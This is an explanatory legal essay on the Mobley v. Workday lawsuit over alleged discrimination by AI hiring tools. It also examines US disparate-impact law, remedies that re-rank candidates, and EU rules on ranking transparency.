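Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday and been rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes one example, in which he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which could indicate his race to a model.

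Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and did not sue the employers. Three more named plaintiffs have joined him, and the case now covers race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists three features in dispute:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
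- Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to favour people like those already there (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Workday disputes this. An earlier, more detailed complaint alleged that a tool called the Workday Assessment Connector detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday replied that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI.

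The connector is not among the three features that Workday's latest brief discusses. Workday says Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé and rates the match from "strong" to "low". A tool could do that without learning from past hires, so the theory of biased training data may fit some features better than others.

The rejections are weak evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about one chance in 2,700 of being rejected 100 times in a row. But if the jobs were more competitive and his chance of an offer was 2% each time, the probability would be 13%. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but an employer's own fixed rule could also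 have caused it.

Workday responds that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). It also says its customers decide which features to switch on and whom to reject.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two main forms of employment discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. An employer that tells its software to reject women is an obvious case.

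Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, whether or not the harm is intended. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a company required diplomas and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven link to the work. In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

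Suppose a screening tool advances 30% of applicants under 40 and 18% of those over 40. The older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for race and sex, a ratio below 80% suggests a disparate impact. The applicants must also identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the gap.

Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works as well and has a smaller impact. The defense is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

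Workday's statement about qualifications therefore answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact. Amazon's recruiting models didn't need a gender field to mark women down. The plaintiffs don't have to prove where a bias came from, because if a feature causes an unjustified gap, it doesn't matter legally whether the training data or something else produced it.

### What the judge has decided

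Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), one problem was that he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

On 12 July 2024, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a software company can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about the screening, and without agent liability the vendor would not be liable either.

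Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers. A recruiter search tool like LinkedIn's comes closer to doing that, so LinkedIn's legal position might differ from Workday's.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of the age claim and join it. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, apparently because its AI can't reject applicants without some involvement by the employer. Judge Lin replied that taking part in a decision includes more than rejecting people automatically. The alleged harm was having to compete "on unequal footing" after the software had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the applicants.

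This is close to the idea behind fair exposure because it treats a low place in the list as an injury even when a human makes the final choice. But Lin was applying what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar", and she did not find that any unequal ranking had occurred.

The main rulings since then are:

- On 29 July 2025, Lin extended the collective to Spotlight and Fetch, which came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, gives this history.
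- On 6 March 2026, a date given by Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. She dismissed some state claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend them (HR Dive).
- On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).
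- On 22 June 2026, Lin let the amended state claims proceed, along with a disability claim about proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add them (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).
- In a ruling reported on 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

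### Where the case stands

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. A class would cover everyone who fits its definition, whereas people have to opt in to the age collective. More than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November, Workday opposed the class and asked Lin to break up the collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday's strongest arguments are about evidence. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who opted in. According to its filings, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. If that is right, the plaintiffs have not yet measured the gap between older and younger applicants that their age claim depends on.

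Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is less persuasive because most applications fail with or without the features. The reports could look alike even if the features lowered older applicants' chances by a third. A useful comparison would use success rates by age, with the features on and off. Workday's own bias tests might help, but the plaintiffs can't see them.

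Sellers writes that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools during the relevant period, while Chang describes the same figure as applications processed. Under either description, the figure counts applications and doesn't measure how many people AI rejected.

### The federal retreat

During the case, the federal government largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule on which the lawsuit depends. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, removed its guidance on AI hiring from its website on 27 January 2025. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

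None of this repealed Title VII's disparate-impact provision, and private applicants can still sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to federal agencies. Workday has argued that part of the age claim depended on deference to the EEOC, but Lin disagreed. Chang argues that the agent theory is also safe from that ruling, because it comes from the statute's text and the ordinary law of agency.

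Even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), though it did file a brief supporting Mobley. The EEOC's retreat still matters, because individual applicants rarely have the data or money to prove a statistical gap. It also gives employers less reason to correct an unequal ranking, since leaving it alone now carries less risk of a government lawsuit and correcting it by race or sex carries at least as much legal risk as before.

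### Correcting a ranking can also be discrimination

That risk exists because Title VII protects men as well as women, and white applicants as well as Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, which an employer can justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the court ruled that plaintiffs from majority groups do not face a higher burden of proof.

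Title VII also has a more specific rule, added in 1991, that bans altering the results of "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether by adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or any other means. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which government employment offices reported a person's test results relative to others of the same race. The ban has no exception for scores known to be biased, so it would cover multiplying women's test scores by 1.5 to offset a bias.

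Whether the ban covers re-ranking in candidate search is unsettled. Behzad and colleagues say it's unclear how hiring law applies to digital hiring systems in general. The case for applying the ban is that a relevance score does the same job as a test, and reordering candidates by gender changes the score's result. The case against is that people in a recruiter's search haven't taken a test. LinkedIn's score also reflects how likely a candidate is to reply, which isn't a measure of ability. The case against seems stronger for LinkedIn than for an employer that scores résumés, and it would fail for the personality tests Mobley says he had to take.

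Even if the ban does not apply, moving a man down because he is a man could still be disparate treatment. The best precedent for allowing it is *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county promoted a woman who scored 73 in her interview over a man who scored 75, in a job category where women held none of the 238 positions. The Supreme Court approved, partly because sex was one factor among several and the county had set no quota. DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, is harder to defend on that basis because it enforces a share at every position. However, it only ranks candidates and doesn't award jobs, and its limits protect whichever gender is short of its share.

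The legal conflict is much weaker for age and disability. The ban on altering test scores mentions neither. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that federal age law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones, and federal disability law bars claims by people who say they were treated worse because they had no disability. So the largest part of the Workday case concerns a group for which federal law would allow a direct correction, although state laws may be stricter.

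### Does re-ranking wrong individuals?

The moral objection to group targets is similar to the legal one. Among the six applicants for the software engineering post, DetGreedy ranks the woman with a score of 0.77 second and moves the man with 0.79 down to third. He has done nothing wrong and may never have benefited from prejudice. If fairness means treating people according to their own qualifications, a better average for women doesn't compensate him. The woman who moves up may not have been harmed by prejudice, either.

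The best reply is that the scores may misstate the applicants' qualifications. Suppose an experiment shows that prejudice lowers every woman's score by 0.03. The women's true scores are then 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, the same as the men's. DetGreedy's order, in which men and women alternate, is then a correct ranking by merit, with a tie at each pair of places. The man in third place has lost only a position that the error gave him. Sorting by the recorded scores would wrong the best woman by placing her behind all three men, though none is better qualified.

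This reply is convincing when the error is known and affects everyone in the group about equally, but it fails when the error is uneven. Suppose the women's average error is still 0.03, but the only inaccurate score belongs to the woman recorded at 0.75, whose true score is 0.84. She is the best of the six applicants, and DetGreedy still ranks her last. It moves the other two women, whose scores were accurate, above better-qualified men, which wrongs those men without helping the woman the rule was meant to help.

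An operator who relies on this reply should therefore measure the error for the specific model and job, especially since audits of résumé models have found biases in both directions. Assuming that groups have equal merit is a weaker basis for moving one person below another than a measured error. Evidence of the error would also usually allow a more targeted remedy, such as removing the feature that causes it.

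### Remedies that leave group membership out of the list

Several remedies reduce the harm without checking applicants' race or sex when the system ranks them. The table's legal assessments, which cover race and sex, are only probable because courts have decided very little about ranking software.

| Remedy | When it uses group membership | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one group's scores | For every applicant | Very high if the score counts as a test |
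| Re-ranking to reach a target share | For every applicant | High for hiring decisions, unsettled for candidate search |
| Adding a fairness penalty in training | In the training examples only | Lower, but largely untested |
| Dropping a criterion that doesn't predict job performance | Only to measure the gap | Low |
| Hiding names, changing a rating scale or correcting for position bias | Never | Very low |
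| Shuffling candidates with similar scores | Never | Very low |

The distinction between designing a system and changing its results comes partly from *Ricci*, where the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A company that trains a fairer model before anyone applies can rely on this, but one that reorders the results afterward is closer to New Haven's position.

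Dropping a criterion also fits disparate-impact law, which favours equally effective alternatives that produce a smaller disparity between groups. For example, if a model marks people down for gaps in employment that don't predict performance, ignoring those gaps helps people who took medical leave without making the employer's hires any worse. But these remedies can't guarantee any group a share of places. Shuffling helps little when one group's scores are far too low, and hiding names leaves other clues to a person's group in the résumé.

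### What European providers can learn or demand

The European Union regulates ranking more directly. Three laws give providers some rights, depending on who they are and where they appear.

| EU law | Who can use it | What they can learn | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-business regulation (2019) | Businesses and freelancers who sell to consumers through a platform, and business websites in search results | The main ranking criteria and why some count for more than others, and whether payment affects rank | For platform sellers, an answer from the platform's complaints system, unless the platform is small |
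| Digital Services Act (2022) | People who post on online platforms | The main criteria behind recommendations, and the reasons if the platform demotes a post as illegal or against its rules | A review of that demotion, by the platform and then by an outside body |
| AI Act (2024) | Job applicants | That the employer is using a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main reasons for the decision |

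A cleaner on a site like TaskRabbit could use the EU's platform-to-business regulation to find out whether completed jobs count for more than ratings. She could not use it to demand the algorithm or learn how her exposure compares with men's. The regulation has applied since July 2020, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it, including its ranking rules, as part of a plan to simplify digital law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before it can be repealed.

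Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a woman whose LinkedIn posts reach few people would get a general description of how the feed works. She has no right to individual reasons if her posts rank low only because the system predicts little interest in them. The Act's duties on very large platforms, which include LinkedIn, may help her more. These platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and give approved researchers access to data for studying such risks. Researchers could then compare the reach of similar posts by women and men, which the women who changed their profiles could not do reliably.

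The AI Act goes furthest for job applicants. It classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. If a system continues to learn while in use, they must also prevent it from taking its own biased outputs as input. Patro and colleagues list limits on collecting and keeping data among the legal obstacles to fair ranking. The Act eases one of these limits by letting developers process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

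These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so they may not protect applicants before then.

None of the three laws entitles a provider to a higher place. An applicant seeking one would have to use equality law, which in the EU also bans unjustified practices that disadvantage a group. The same law limits remedies that take group membership into account. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such a preference in jobs where women were under-represented, provided that the employer assessed each man individually and could still choose him. An algorithm that automatically moves women up without anyone considering the men they pass looks more like the rule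 rejected in *Kalanke*.
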